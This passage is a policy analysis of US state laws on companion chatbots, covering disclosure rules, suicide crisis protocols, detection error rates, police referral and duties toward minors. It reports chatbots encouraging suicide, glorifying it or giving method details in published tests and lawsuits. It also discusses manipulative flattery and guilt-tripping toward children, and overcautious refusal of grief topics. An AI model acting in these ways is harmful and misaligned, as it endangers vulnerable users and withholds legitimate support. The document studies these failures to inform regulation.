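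The effect on emotional support is less clear. In *Psychological, relational, and emotional effects of self-disclosure after conversations with a chatbot* (2018), Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner told some of their 98 participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. Talking about feelings helped both groups equally. But *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Labelling a chatbot may therefore take away some of the comfort it gives, at least at first. Neither paper followed the users whom repeated reminders mostly reach, who have already spent months with a companion they know to be artificial.

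The closest evidence on break reminders comes from gambling. Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths (2014) studied a pop-up on a gambling website that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games, comparing 400,000 sessions before its introduction with 400,000 after. The number of sessions that stopped at that point rose from five to 45, but most players who saw the message kept playing. The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, and slot machines don't offer companionship as chatbots can. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a reminder every three hours will persuade many users to stop.

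In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that people who seek out a companion chatbot already know it isn't human, and that knowing this doesn't prevent attachment. The knowledge may even encourage attachment, since people confide more readily in something they think won't judge them. A reminder therefore gives these users no new information. It may also deepen the distress that brought an isolated person to the app, by underlining that their main source of support isn't human.

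The argument is plausible, but it rests on earlier research into how people relate to chatbots, not on a trial of reminders, and the researchers call for further work on how and when to remind people. It is also weaker against some rules than others. Wongbandue evidently did not know what he was talking to, and a child may know at the start but lose track later. A quiet label lets such users see that they are talking to a chatbot without interrupting a painful conversation. Operators can also word a notice kindly, since most of these statutes fix only its content. But none of the timed rules in New York, Washington or Georgia lets an operator delay a reminder that falls due while a user is describing suicidal thoughts. The researchers' objection seems right here, and letting operators postpone the reminder briefly would address it with little downside.

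### Which versions are workable?

The permanent label is the best option. The operator does not need to observe anything about the user, ordinary software can display the label every time, and a regulator can check it by opening the app. Because the label is the same for everyone, it also avoids a problem with Connecticut's timed alternative, which requires hourly disclosure to anyone under 18 whether or not the operator knows the user's age. The label's benefit is probably small, because people stop noticing labels, but so is its potential for harm.

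Timed reminders also make technical sense once someone defines how to measure the time, and until then operators can make up for the missing definition by counting generously. Hourly reminders for minors also require knowing who is a minor. The benefit of timed reminders is less clear. A reminder every three hours never reaches a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every night, and there is no good evidence that it shortens sessions or loosens attachment among the heavy users who do see it. States could reasonably keep the reminders while someone tests them, but they should not count them as a main protection.

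California's reasonable-person test is the vaguest about when a chatbot must give notice, but this causes little trouble in practice because an operator in doubt can show the notice to everyone. Utah's rule for commercial bots is narrower than it looks, because it requires a truthful answer only when someone asks directly, and a customer who is completely deceived has no reason to ask.

The ban on claiming to be human is the hardest rule to carry out and probably the most valuable. Operators cannot guarantee compliance, so the rule makes sense only if it requires "reasonable measures", as it does in Washington and Connecticut, and regulators will need tests that separate sincere questions from fiction. But the ban applies when a user is in doubt and wants to know, unlike a notice shown two hours earlier. Limiting it to minors, as Georgia did, leaves out confused adults like Wongbandue and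 saves operators very little work, since a model that can answer a child truthfully can also answer an adult truthfully.

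## What must a chatbot do when a user may be suicidal?

All twelve companion laws require operators to have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting suicidal or self-harm statements and responding to them. Tobey and colleagues note that the laws usually make the protocol a condition of offering the chatbot at all. People who are thinking about suicide often don't say so, and the operator has to infer it from what they write about other things.

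### What the protocol must contain

Oregon's law requires all six steps of a full protocol. The operator must detect a user's suicidal statements, stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, refer the user to a crisis line, take further action if the danger continues, publish the procedure, and report every year how often it made referrals.

New York requires much less. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion needs a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) or expressions of self-harm, and it must refer the user to a crisis service. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) sets a higher standard by requiring "evidence-based methods" for detection. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) requires evidence-based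 methods for "measuring" suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has almost the same phrase at the end of its section on reporting, although Tobey and colleagues describe Hawaii's law as the only one besides Oregon's that refers even indirectly to clinical practice.

None of these laws defines "evidence-based". In health care, measuring suicidal thoughts usually involves asking the patient. The body that accredits American healthcare organisations requires mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or over with a validated tool, as Peart, Hafner and Rocher note in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). Evidence that a questionnaire works doesn't show that a chatbot can detect suicidal thoughts by scanning ordinary messages. An operator could probably meet Oregon's standard by testing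 its detector on conversations that clinicians have labelled. It could also have the chatbot ask the user directly, which fits the word "measuring" better.

The second step is to control what the chatbot writes. Oregon's protocol must prevent content that "encourages" suicide or self-harm. California's must prevent "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", whether or not it encourages either. California operators will also have to report how they prohibit a chatbot response "about" suicidal ideation, whereas Hawaii's otherwise similar sentence uses "promoting". Taken literally, California's wording would require the chatbot to drop the subject as soon as a user raised it. The legislature is very unlikely to have wanted that, since the same law requires the operator to refer the user to help, and the sensible reading is that California's wording means the same as Hawaii's. But a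 cautious legal department could choose the literal reading, and the chatbot would then give the user a phone number and change the subject.

Referral is the easiest step because it doesn't depend on the model. Oregon requires operators to provide contact details and a hyperlink for 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. If they identify a user as under 25, they may instead offer a youthline, where young people support their peers.

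Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require operators to do more when the danger is severe or continues. Colorado's operators must set escalation steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to PolicyRisk's *Colorado HB26-1263* (2026), and an earlier draft from the Georgia General Assembly used nearly the same words. Oregon's operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The law doesn't specify the intervention, which could be a blunter message, an end to the role-play, a button that dials the lifeline or contact with a human being.

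According to Peart and colleagues, an expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology separated acute warning signs, such as threatening suicide or looking for a way to do it, from broader ones, such as hopelessness and withdrawal. Acute signs call for immediate help, and broader ones call for contact with a mental health professional. An operator could base its escalation steps on that distinction. California's Adam's Law takes a similar approach, but only for children. When a threat is credible and imminent, the operator must alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

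| State | Standard for detection | If the danger continues | Publication and reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Evidence-based measurement | No specific duty | Protocol on the operator's website; yearly report to the Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027 |
| New York | Reasonable efforts | No specific duty | None in the crisis section |
| Oregon | Evidence-based detection | Further intervention, based on clinical best practices | Protocol and yearly report on public websites |
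| Hawaii | Evidence-based measurement | No specific duty | Yearly report to the health department from January 2028 |
| Colorado | A process for responding to prompts about suicide | Escalation steps | Yearly report to the attorney general from July 2027 |

Some states want protocols to cover more than suicide and general self-harm. According to MultiState, Connecticut and Rhode Island add harm to others, and Georgia and Washington add self-harm related to eating disorders.

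California's yearly reports will be as hard to interpret as Rhode Island's. Operators must report the number of referral notifications in the previous calendar year, but the report may contain "only the information listed", which doesn't include the number of users or the detector's error rate. The Office of Suicide Prevention will therefore publish a count that nobody can turn into a rate without figures from elsewhere. Hawaii has the same restriction. The count also depends on the product's design. If a banner appears ten times to one person in one night, that is arguably ten notifications, but if the model writes "please call 988", the operator may not log anything.

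### How detection works

The crudest detector searches messages for listed words. It flags "this exam is killing me" but misses "they'd all be better off without me". Larger companies therefore add classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and score each message by how likely it is to express suicidal intent. Any message that scores above a threshold set by the company triggers the response. A lower threshold catches more people in danger, but it also flags more people who aren't, such as someone quoting a song.

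According to its published policy, OpenAI flags content with classifiers, blocklists and "reasoning models" (language models that work through a question before answering), and staff may review what these systems flag. The policy appears in *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on crisis detection.

A second kind of detector reads the whole conversation. It can detect that a user joked about dying an hour after a break-up, but it costs more to run, and the company has to decide how far back it should look. If it starts afresh with every new chat, it can't connect hints that a user drops in separate chats.

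The third safeguard is the chatbot's own training. A model trained to recognise distress can respond to it in its next sentence, without a separate alarm. It can also ask the user a question, which a classifier cannot do. The weakness is that the same model is also handling the user's request, and in a companion app it may be playing a character who would never break the mood.

All three do worse with hints than with plain statements. Peart and colleagues give the example of a student who wants help with coursework and mentions, over a long conversation, poor sleep, a lost appetite and missed classes. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of these messages if each scored 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would flag this student, but also a large share of all students in exam season.

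Peart and colleagues collect several earlier results showing how much chatbots' responses depend on the way users present suicidal thoughts. DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of implicit ones. In simulations where users hinted at suicide through culturally specific references, GPT-4o recognised the risk in 8.3% of its responses and the newer GPT-5 in 41.7%. Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same user messages either in one prompt or over a five-turn conversation. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases with the single prompt and 50% with the conversation.

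Trained staff also miss hints that someone is suicidal. Among 1,538 people in Britain who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at the final contact. The duties in the state laws begin when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts, so chatbots don't have to detect every suicidal user, something psychiatric services can't do. Peart and colleagues point out that California's and New York's laws therefore leave out distress that emerges indirectly.

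### Two tests published in autumn 2026

Peart and colleagues of the Oxford Internet Institute published an experiment in November 2026. They and three experienced community mental health support workers wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for everyday help, such as a reply to a friend or a dinner made from pasta and an egg, and reveals five cues in passing. No single cue indicates a crisis, but the five together should worry a reader. The support workers decided what a good response would be in each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

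The researchers then gave six models the same cues, either all in one message at the 21st turn or spread across the conversation up to that point. They ran more than 7,400 conversations.

| Models | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues scattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

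The exact percentages depend on the three support workers' standard, and experts differ. Three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies in another study agreed poorly. But Peart and colleagues applied one standard to both arrangements, so a strict standard cannot by itself explain why four models nearly stopped responding once the cues were scattered. The two Claude models' results are encouraging for legislators because they show that a company can do much better with existing technology. Even so, Claude Opus 5, the best of the six, fell short in 13% of the conversations with scattered cues.

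In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues, most of whom work at Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested how chatbots handle the more obvious kind of crisis. They ran the tests between May and July and published the results in October. They invented six people, from a teenage girl to an elderly person, and made two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. A language model played these people in 20-turn conversations with eight chatbots on their public interfaces. The chatbots were three Character.AI personas (a best friend, a therapist and a bully), the companion app Replika and four general assistants. Each version of each person had ten conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 960. Another model, GPT-5.4, then marked harmful behaviour in each reply, such as agreeing that the user's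 situation was hopeless, glorifying suicide or giving information about methods.

The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general assistants 5.0, but the general assistants varied widely. Grok 4.3 averaged 12, about as bad as the companion apps, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell between them. Even the two safest assistants had at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations, although Liao and colleagues regard most of these as isolated misjudgements. The companion apps did badly with both versions of the invented people, but glorification, encouragement to act and information about methods were much more common once the user had a plan, when these behaviours are most dangerous.

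These figures rest heavily on an AI judge. Six experts reviewed the definitions the judge used, but that doesn't verify its verdicts, and the judge is an OpenAI model that rated another OpenAI model among the chatbots tested. The gap between the best and worst chatbots is probably too wide for errors or bias in the judge to explain. The test also doesn't show that any company broke an American law, because the invented users were Singaporean, some of their messages were in Singlish, and an operator may show New York's required notice only to people in New York.

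GPT-5.5 was one of the two safest chatbots in Singapore's test, but it was also one of the four that nearly always missed scattered cues in Oxford's. The tests differed in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that the user was openly suicidal in Singapore's and only hinted at trouble in Oxford's. A company can therefore score well on the kind of crisis the statutes describe and still miss most people who raise the subject indirectly. A state that wants to know whether a protocol works should ask for results on both kinds of test.

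### What a flag is worth

Explicit statements are easier to detect, but they are rare, which limits how an operator can safely respond to an alarm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Peart and colleagues still relied on that estimate a year later. They also cite OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the California committee's analysis converts into roughly 560,000 people a week. That implies ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, of whom about 1.2 million showed explicit suicidal indicators each week.

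On a smaller service with a million weekly users, a rate of 0.15% means that 1,500 people show explicit signs. If a detector had a sensitivity of 90%, it would flag 1,350 of them and miss 150. If its specificity were 99%, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users would have shown the signs, so about 12% of the flags would be right.

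| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity | 99% specificity, signs ten times as common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users who show explicit signs | 1,500 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 | 13,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 999 | 9,850 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% | 58% |

Cutting the false alarms to a tenth raises the share of flags that are correct to about 57%. An unimproved detector does as well on a service where the signs are ten times as common, which might be true of an app that attracts lonely or distressed people. An error rate measured on one product is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the same detector's flags on another.

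The assumed 99% is also harder to reach than it sounds, because it applies to people, while a classifier judges individual messages. If mistakes were independent, a classifier that was right about 99% of harmless messages would wrongly flag, at least once, 63% of users who sent 100 such messages in a week. To keep that figure at 1%, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 messages. In practice the requirement is less strict because mistakes cluster. A novelist with a suicidal character will be flagged repeatedly, while most people never will be.

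A hotline link is worth showing even if only 12% of the people who see it may be in danger. Nearly 10,000 people see a phone number they didn't need, which irritates them briefly, and 1,350 people who may be in danger see it when it could matter. The operator might even choose a lower threshold to reach some of the 150 it missed. But if the threshold is too low, the link will appear so often when people don't need it that they learn to ignore it.

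The same flags would be too unreliable to justify calling the police, because officers would visit more than seven people who had shown no explicit sign for every one who had. Calling a parent is less drastic, but a false alarm can still reveal a teenager's private thoughts, and in a violent home it could put the teenager in danger. Even at 99.9% specificity, more than four calls in ten would be mistakes. An operator that wants to do more than show the link needs stronger evidence first, such as the user's answer to a direct question, repeated statements, or a trained person's review of the conversation.

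### The proposal to pause the conversation

California considered a bill, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin's AB 1988 (the PAUSE Act), that would have required chatbot operators to identify "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Operators would have had to identify them from context, not keywords alone. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have had to warn the user in nonjudgmental language and display the 988 contact details. After a second within 72 hours, it would have had to stop replying until an employee or agent of the operator had read the exchange and decided what to do under the operator's published policy. The options included ending the pause, closing the account and notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities".

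The bill's two policy committees in the Assembly voted 14–0 and 16–0 for it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026). Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a crisis-care provider, sponsored it. The privacy committee's summary mentions only one opponent, the California Broadband & Video Association, which objected to the broad definition of a companion chatbot and preferred New York's. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where a committee cancelled its final hearing on 26 June at Pellerin's request, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026).

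The best argument for a pause comes from the lawsuits. One family alleges that a 23-year-old Texan spent his last four hours in a conversation with ChatGPT that encouraged him to die. Unlike a phone number on the screen, a pause would have stopped that conversation.

But the April version replaced the February version's 20-minute pause, which needed no reviewer, with a wait for human review that had no deadline. The bill's findings state that "time-based pauses" can make a crisis less intense by interrupting rumination. This supports a short break, but not leaving someone without a reply all night because the reviewers are asleep. In a survey for the charity Mental Health UK, which Peart and colleagues cite, 20% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said that it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, and 9% said that it had triggered thoughts of suicide or self-harm.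 Silence from the chatbot might be the worst response for someone in the first group.

The reviews would also have been a lot of work. Suppose that one in ten of the 11,335 flagged users in the example were flagged again within 72 hours, and that a careful review takes ten minutes. The reviews would take about 190 hours a week, or five full-time reviewers for every million users. A service with 800 million users would need nearly 4,000. A large company could hire them, but a small one would struggle to cover nights and weekends. The reviewers would also need clinical training, because otherwise the person deciding to end the pause would be no better at judging suicide risk than the classifier.

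A better version would combine the two drafts. The conversation would pause for 20 minutes, during which the user could reach the lifeline with one tap, and a reviewer would read only the most serious cases. Operators could already use this as their "additional intervention" under Oregon's law if clinicians helped design it.

### Telling the authorities

The California, New York, Oregon and Hawaii laws don't require an operator to call the police about a suicidal user. Colorado requires referrals to go to crisis services, "not law enforcement", according to PolicyRisk's summary. Companies sometimes contact the police voluntarily, mostly over threats to others. In September 2026 Anthropic detected messages in which a Florida woman told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. The company alerted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. In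 June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) use both cases in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* to set out the privacy objection and a reply to it. The objection is that a conversation with a chatbot is private, because the user wrote to get an answer and neither published the text nor addressed it to another person. If the company scans the text for danger, has staff read it and passes it to the police, it is then used to investigate and perhaps prosecute the user, who may have made no preparations to act. A warrant requires suspicion before a search, whereas here the company searches everyone and decides by its own criteria whom to report.

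Suicidal users face a further harm. Cheon and colleagues cite warnings from earlier research that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation. People who expect that will stop confiding. They may confide in a machine partly because it feels safe. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, people who believed their interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing personal things and showed sadness more intensely.

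The argument for referral is that confidentiality has never been absolute, and that a conversation isn't the user's concern alone when someone else's life is at risk. Doctors and therapists may break confidentiality when a patient poses a serious danger, and federal law lets email providers disclose messages in an emergency to prevent death or serious injury. Cheon and colleagues accept such referrals as narrow exceptions. Their framework requires serious harm, a judgement based on facts or good faith and, normally, an identifiable target. They also want a person to review each case first, and want companies to disclose the deciding factors in advance. But three evaluators who examined 27 public documents from six large American AI companies found no specific factual thresholds for a referral, and no statement of whether the user would learn of it afterwards.

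The reply is convincing for threats to other people but much weaker for suicide. The potential victim of a shooting can't protect themselves because they don't know about the conversation, so someone else has to act. With a suicidal user, the chatbot can respond directly by offering a crisis line, asking what is happening or suggesting they call a friend. The people who would stay silent for fear of the police are also the people the protocol is meant to reach. For them, a police referral makes sense only as a last resort, when a trained reviewer believes that an attempt is imminent and the person has not responded to any offer of help. States could require operators to publish that threshold with the rest of the crisis protocol, so that users would know before confiding in a chatbot when doing so might lead to a police visit.

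## What is forbidden with minors, and how does a company know a user's age?

Crisis protocols protect users of every age, but most companion laws also impose duties that apply only when the user is under 18. Tobey and colleagues found that only two of the twelve laws, New York's and Rhode Island's, had no such duties. New York has since added many, in a ban on "unsafe" features that its governor signed in October.

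A typical law requires an operator to block sexually explicit content, avoid offering points or other rewards for longer use, keep the chatbot from making a child emotionally dependent on it, and give parents tools to manage privacy settings and screen time. Emotional dependence is especially hard to prevent because it can develop over months from replies that each look harmless. An operator can't apply these rules to children alone unless it knows which users are children.

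### Connecticut's abandoned capability test

Most states require operators to take measures against harmful outputs, but Connecticut nearly banned operators from offering children any chatbot that could produce them. Its committee draft of April 2026 prohibited providing a companion to a minor if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was "capable of" any of eight things, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). These included encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic interaction and putting the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. The list also included giving rewards on a variable schedule, which keeps people playing because the rewards are unpredictable, like a slot machine's payouts. Each violation could have cost up to $25,000, and families could have sued for punitive damages.

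The Senate dropped the test later that month, in an amendment that replaced the whole bill. According to CT Mirror (2026), Republican Senator Rob Sampson complained during the debate that it was the third or fourth such amendment in about 24 hours. The speed may explain why so many accounts of the law are wrong. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) and the September comparison by Tobey and colleagues both describe the dropped test as part of the law. Even the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research left "capable of" in the headings of its analysis of the amended bill.

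Instead, the act that the Connecticut General Assembly passed lets an operator serve minors if it has put in place measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviours. So none of the twelve companion laws contains a capability test.

The test would have been nearly impossible to pass, because a language model can produce far more conversations than anyone can check. If an operator runs 100,000 test conversations and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 100,000. If minors have a million conversations with the chatbot every day, up to about 30 of them could still contain violations. The result also holds only for conversations like the ones in the test, and the operator has to repeat the test whenever it updates the model.

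The words "reasonably foreseeable" would not have protected operators much. Every major assistant has already misbehaved in some conversations in published tests, so an operator could hardly claim that it had not foreseen a failure. DLA Piper concluded that the rule might function as a ban on providing chatbots to anyone under 18 in Connecticut.

There is still a good argument for a rule based on what the chatbot does. A company that can't make a product safe for children should not offer it to them, and a rule that only requires precautions lets the company keep serving them as long as it can document its efforts. It is also easier for a prosecutor to show what a chatbot did than to show that the company's precautions were inadequate. This argument is convincing for a romance app, which normally flirts with its users. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that breaks a rule once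 in 100,000 conversations, but the draft treated both the same way. A state could keep most of the benefit by setting a maximum failure rate on a specified test.

California had already had this dispute in 2025, when its legislature passed AB 1064, a bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan with prohibitions much like those in Connecticut's draft. According to DLA Piper, Governor Newsom vetoed it because the prohibitions were so broad that they might effectively have banned children from using conversational bots. AB 1064 defined companion chatbots more narrowly than Connecticut's draft, which seemed to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers.

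Connecticut's replacement is also weak because the act does not define "industry standards". Companies can differ widely, as the Oxford test of scattered warning signs showed for a different skill. If the phrase means what most companies do, an operator could comply by doing little. The requirement will become stricter over time only if courts read the phrase as good practice or an outside body writes a standard.

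The act also bars operators' chatbots from using eight manipulative techniques, but only when the technique is "intended to extend interaction". The techniques include excessive praise, simulated loneliness when a child wants to leave, and encouragement to keep things from parents. Intent is hard to prove here because a model may learn to flatter from users giving flattering replies higher ratings during training, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. California's new law does not require intent for most of the same behaviours.

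### Adam's Law in full

SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, is the most detailed state law on chatbots and children. Bauer-Kahan is one of its three authors, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The law covers the same companion chatbots as SB 243, which probably include the large general-purpose assistants. It excludes chatbots that colleges offer only for education or that employers offer only to their staff.

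An operator that admits children must assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot before releasing it. According to the text published by GovBuddy, the assessment must evaluate four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. After the assessment, the operator must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and publish a child safety policy that describes its protections.

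Four default settings apply to every child, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot may not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- It may not send push notifications.
- A single session may last no more than one hour.
- A child may spend no more than two hours a day on all of the operator's companion chatbots together.

The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Memory may be on by default for them if the operator has effective controls to stop it from weakening the safety measures. The law also exempts information needed for a child's safety, so a suicide detector may still use earlier chats.

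If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. A 17-year-old whose parents never set one up is limited to two hours a day, even for schoolwork. The limit covers only one operator's products, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot.

The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour towards children. Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating. Others concern the child's relationship with the chatbot, which may not express or simulate romantic interest in the child, claim to be human or to have emotions, or claim to understand the child because of a special bond. It may not discourage breaks, ask for gifts to keep the relationship going or help the child hide usage from parents. It also may not give excessive praise or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional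 support.

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a child, California's law lets the operator either notify a parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The operator may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) described a stricter duty, reporting that operators will have to alert parents. If an operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

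Operators may not sell children's personal information or use what a child says about themselves in a chat to target advertising. They may show clearly labelled advertisements based on what the child is looking for in the current session.

Independent auditors will check all this every two years, starting in 2029 for chatbots already on the market. A chatbot first released after that date needs an audit before release. The operator must write a summary of the audit for the attorney general and publish a shorter one, which is all that parents will see. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

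The law sets civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost a company up to $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue for damages, but emotional distress must be serious and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Earlier drafts published by CalMatters (2026) contained two stronger provisions that were later dropped, punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors.

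| Date | What starts in California |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | Age determination, on a literal reading; SB 243's duties towards known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, default limits, barred behaviours, the children's crisis protocol and data rules |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first test of the controls with children and parents, and for the attorney general's complaint system |
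| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits, for operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits extend to smaller operators |

These dates appear to contain a drafting mistake. The section that deletes SB 243's duties towards minors has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year. The new duties start six months later. Unless the legislature fixes this, the three-hour reminders for minors and the rule against sexually explicit material will lapse for those six months, though most operators will presumably keep their existing safeguards running.

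California did ban one product outright. SB 867, signed the same day, places a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, Lecher reported. A ban is easier to justify for toys than for general-purpose assistants. The toymaker knows that its customers are children, so nobody has to estimate a user's age, and a child loses much less without a chatbot toy than a teenager does without an assistant.

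### Which of these duties can an operator carry out?

| Duty | How an operator can carry it out | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit sessions and daily use | A timer on the server | Users without accounts, and other companies' apps |
| Turn off notifications and memory | A setting | Almost none |
| Block sexual content | Filters and training | Coded language, role-play and sex education |
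| Avoid romantic interest | System instructions, training and filters | Telling romance from fiction or schoolwork |
| Avoid guilt and pressure when a child leaves | Training, and tests of how conversations end | Subtle pressure |
| Avoid excessive praise and dependence | Mostly training | No agreed measure |

Fiction is again a difficult case. A pupil learning the part of Juliet may ask a chatbot to read Romeo. California's wording should allow this, because Romeo's lines express interest in Juliet and not in the child. Connecticut requires measures against "any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction" with a minor, which could cover the rehearsal. In either state, a filter will have difficulty distinguishing rehearsal from romantic interaction with the child, since some teenagers will use a play as a pretext.

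California allows a chatbot to give a child emotional support but bars it from *encouraging reliance* on itself for that support. If a child who has just lost a grandparent wants to talk, the chatbot can comfort the child and ask who else might help, but it should not say that it will always understand better than the family does. An operator that wanted to avoid all risk might train the chatbot to refuse the subject, which would leave the child worse off. FPF points out that Connecticut's act does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence" either.

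The evidence that manipulative design harms children is still incomplete. In its analysis of a related bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that many studies and reports point to the addictive nature of companion chatbots and call for further research. It added that the full effects of replacing human connection with AI, especially on children, are unknown. The case for the rules therefore rests partly on common sense. Even without trial evidence of harm, few people would defend a product that tells a 13-year-old it will be lonely if they go to bed.

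Some of this behaviour is easy to test for. An auditor can create accounts for fictional teenagers, say goodbye several hundred times in different ways and count how often the chatbot tries to make the user feel guilty, says it is lonely or offers to share a secret. Running the same test before and after an update would show whether these responses had become more common. Excessive praise is harder to count because it depends on the context. "This is brilliant" may be fair for one poem but flattery for another, so the auditor would need several human raters and should report how often they disagreed.

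Looking at how the company trained the model would also help. If a developer rewards a model for long sessions, the model may learn to make users feel guilty about leaving, even if nobody instructed it to. Connecticut's ban on "optimizing user engagement" in a way that disregards the other rules could apply to this kind of training. An operator that rents its model usually can't see how the developer trained it, but the operator can test the finished chatbot and ask the developer for a promise in the contract.

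### When does an operator "know" that a user is a child?

SB 243 requires actual knowledge that a user is a minor, which means adults don't have to prove their age but also gives operators an incentive not to ask. Connecticut and Oregon also cover users whom the operator "has reason to believe" are under 18. FPF thinks this may require operators to consider contextual signals. A user who mentions an eighth-grade maths test gives the operator reason to suspect they are a minor, although they could also be a teacher.

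Connecticut's act also has a defence that may undo much of this. An operator commits no violation if, *before* providing the companion, it knew or had reason to believe that the user was an adult. A 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth at sign-up has arguably given the operator such a reason, and the defence might still apply if the child later mentions school. The wording would also allow a court to hold that a typed birth date is no reason to believe a user is an adult, since children are known to lie about their age online.

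According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado and Georgia require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

California's Adam's Law relies first on the user's device to determine age. Under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, an app must request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when someone downloads and opens the app. If that doesn't establish the user's age, the operator must rely on an age determination under another California statute. Alternatively, the operator can give every user the protections for children without determining their ages, but it still may not lift the time limits and other defaults until it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult.

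| Standard | Example | What the operator must do about age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | California's SB 243 | Nothing, unless it learns that a user is a minor |
| Reason to believe | Connecticut, Oregon | Take account of evidence it already has |
| Duty to estimate | Colorado; Georgia where sexual content is a risk | Use commercially reasonable methods |
| Determine or protect everyone | California's Adam's Law | Obtain an age signal, or treat all users as children |

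An operator can also exclude children altogether. Under Adam's Law, an operator that does so must still determine users' ages and publish a description of its method, but it is exempt from the risk assessments, the default limits and the list of barred behaviours. For a company with few young users, this will often be the cheapest choice. But a child who gets past the age check has none of the protections, because the operator has not built them.

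### How age estimation works and how it fails

The simplest way to learn a user's age is to ask. This is free and collects little data, but it doesn't stop children who lie. An age bracket sent by the device is more reliable, because a parent may have set up the phone, but a child who borrows a parent's tablet will appear to be an adult. A chatbot in a web browser may not receive an age bracket, because the user has not downloaded an app.

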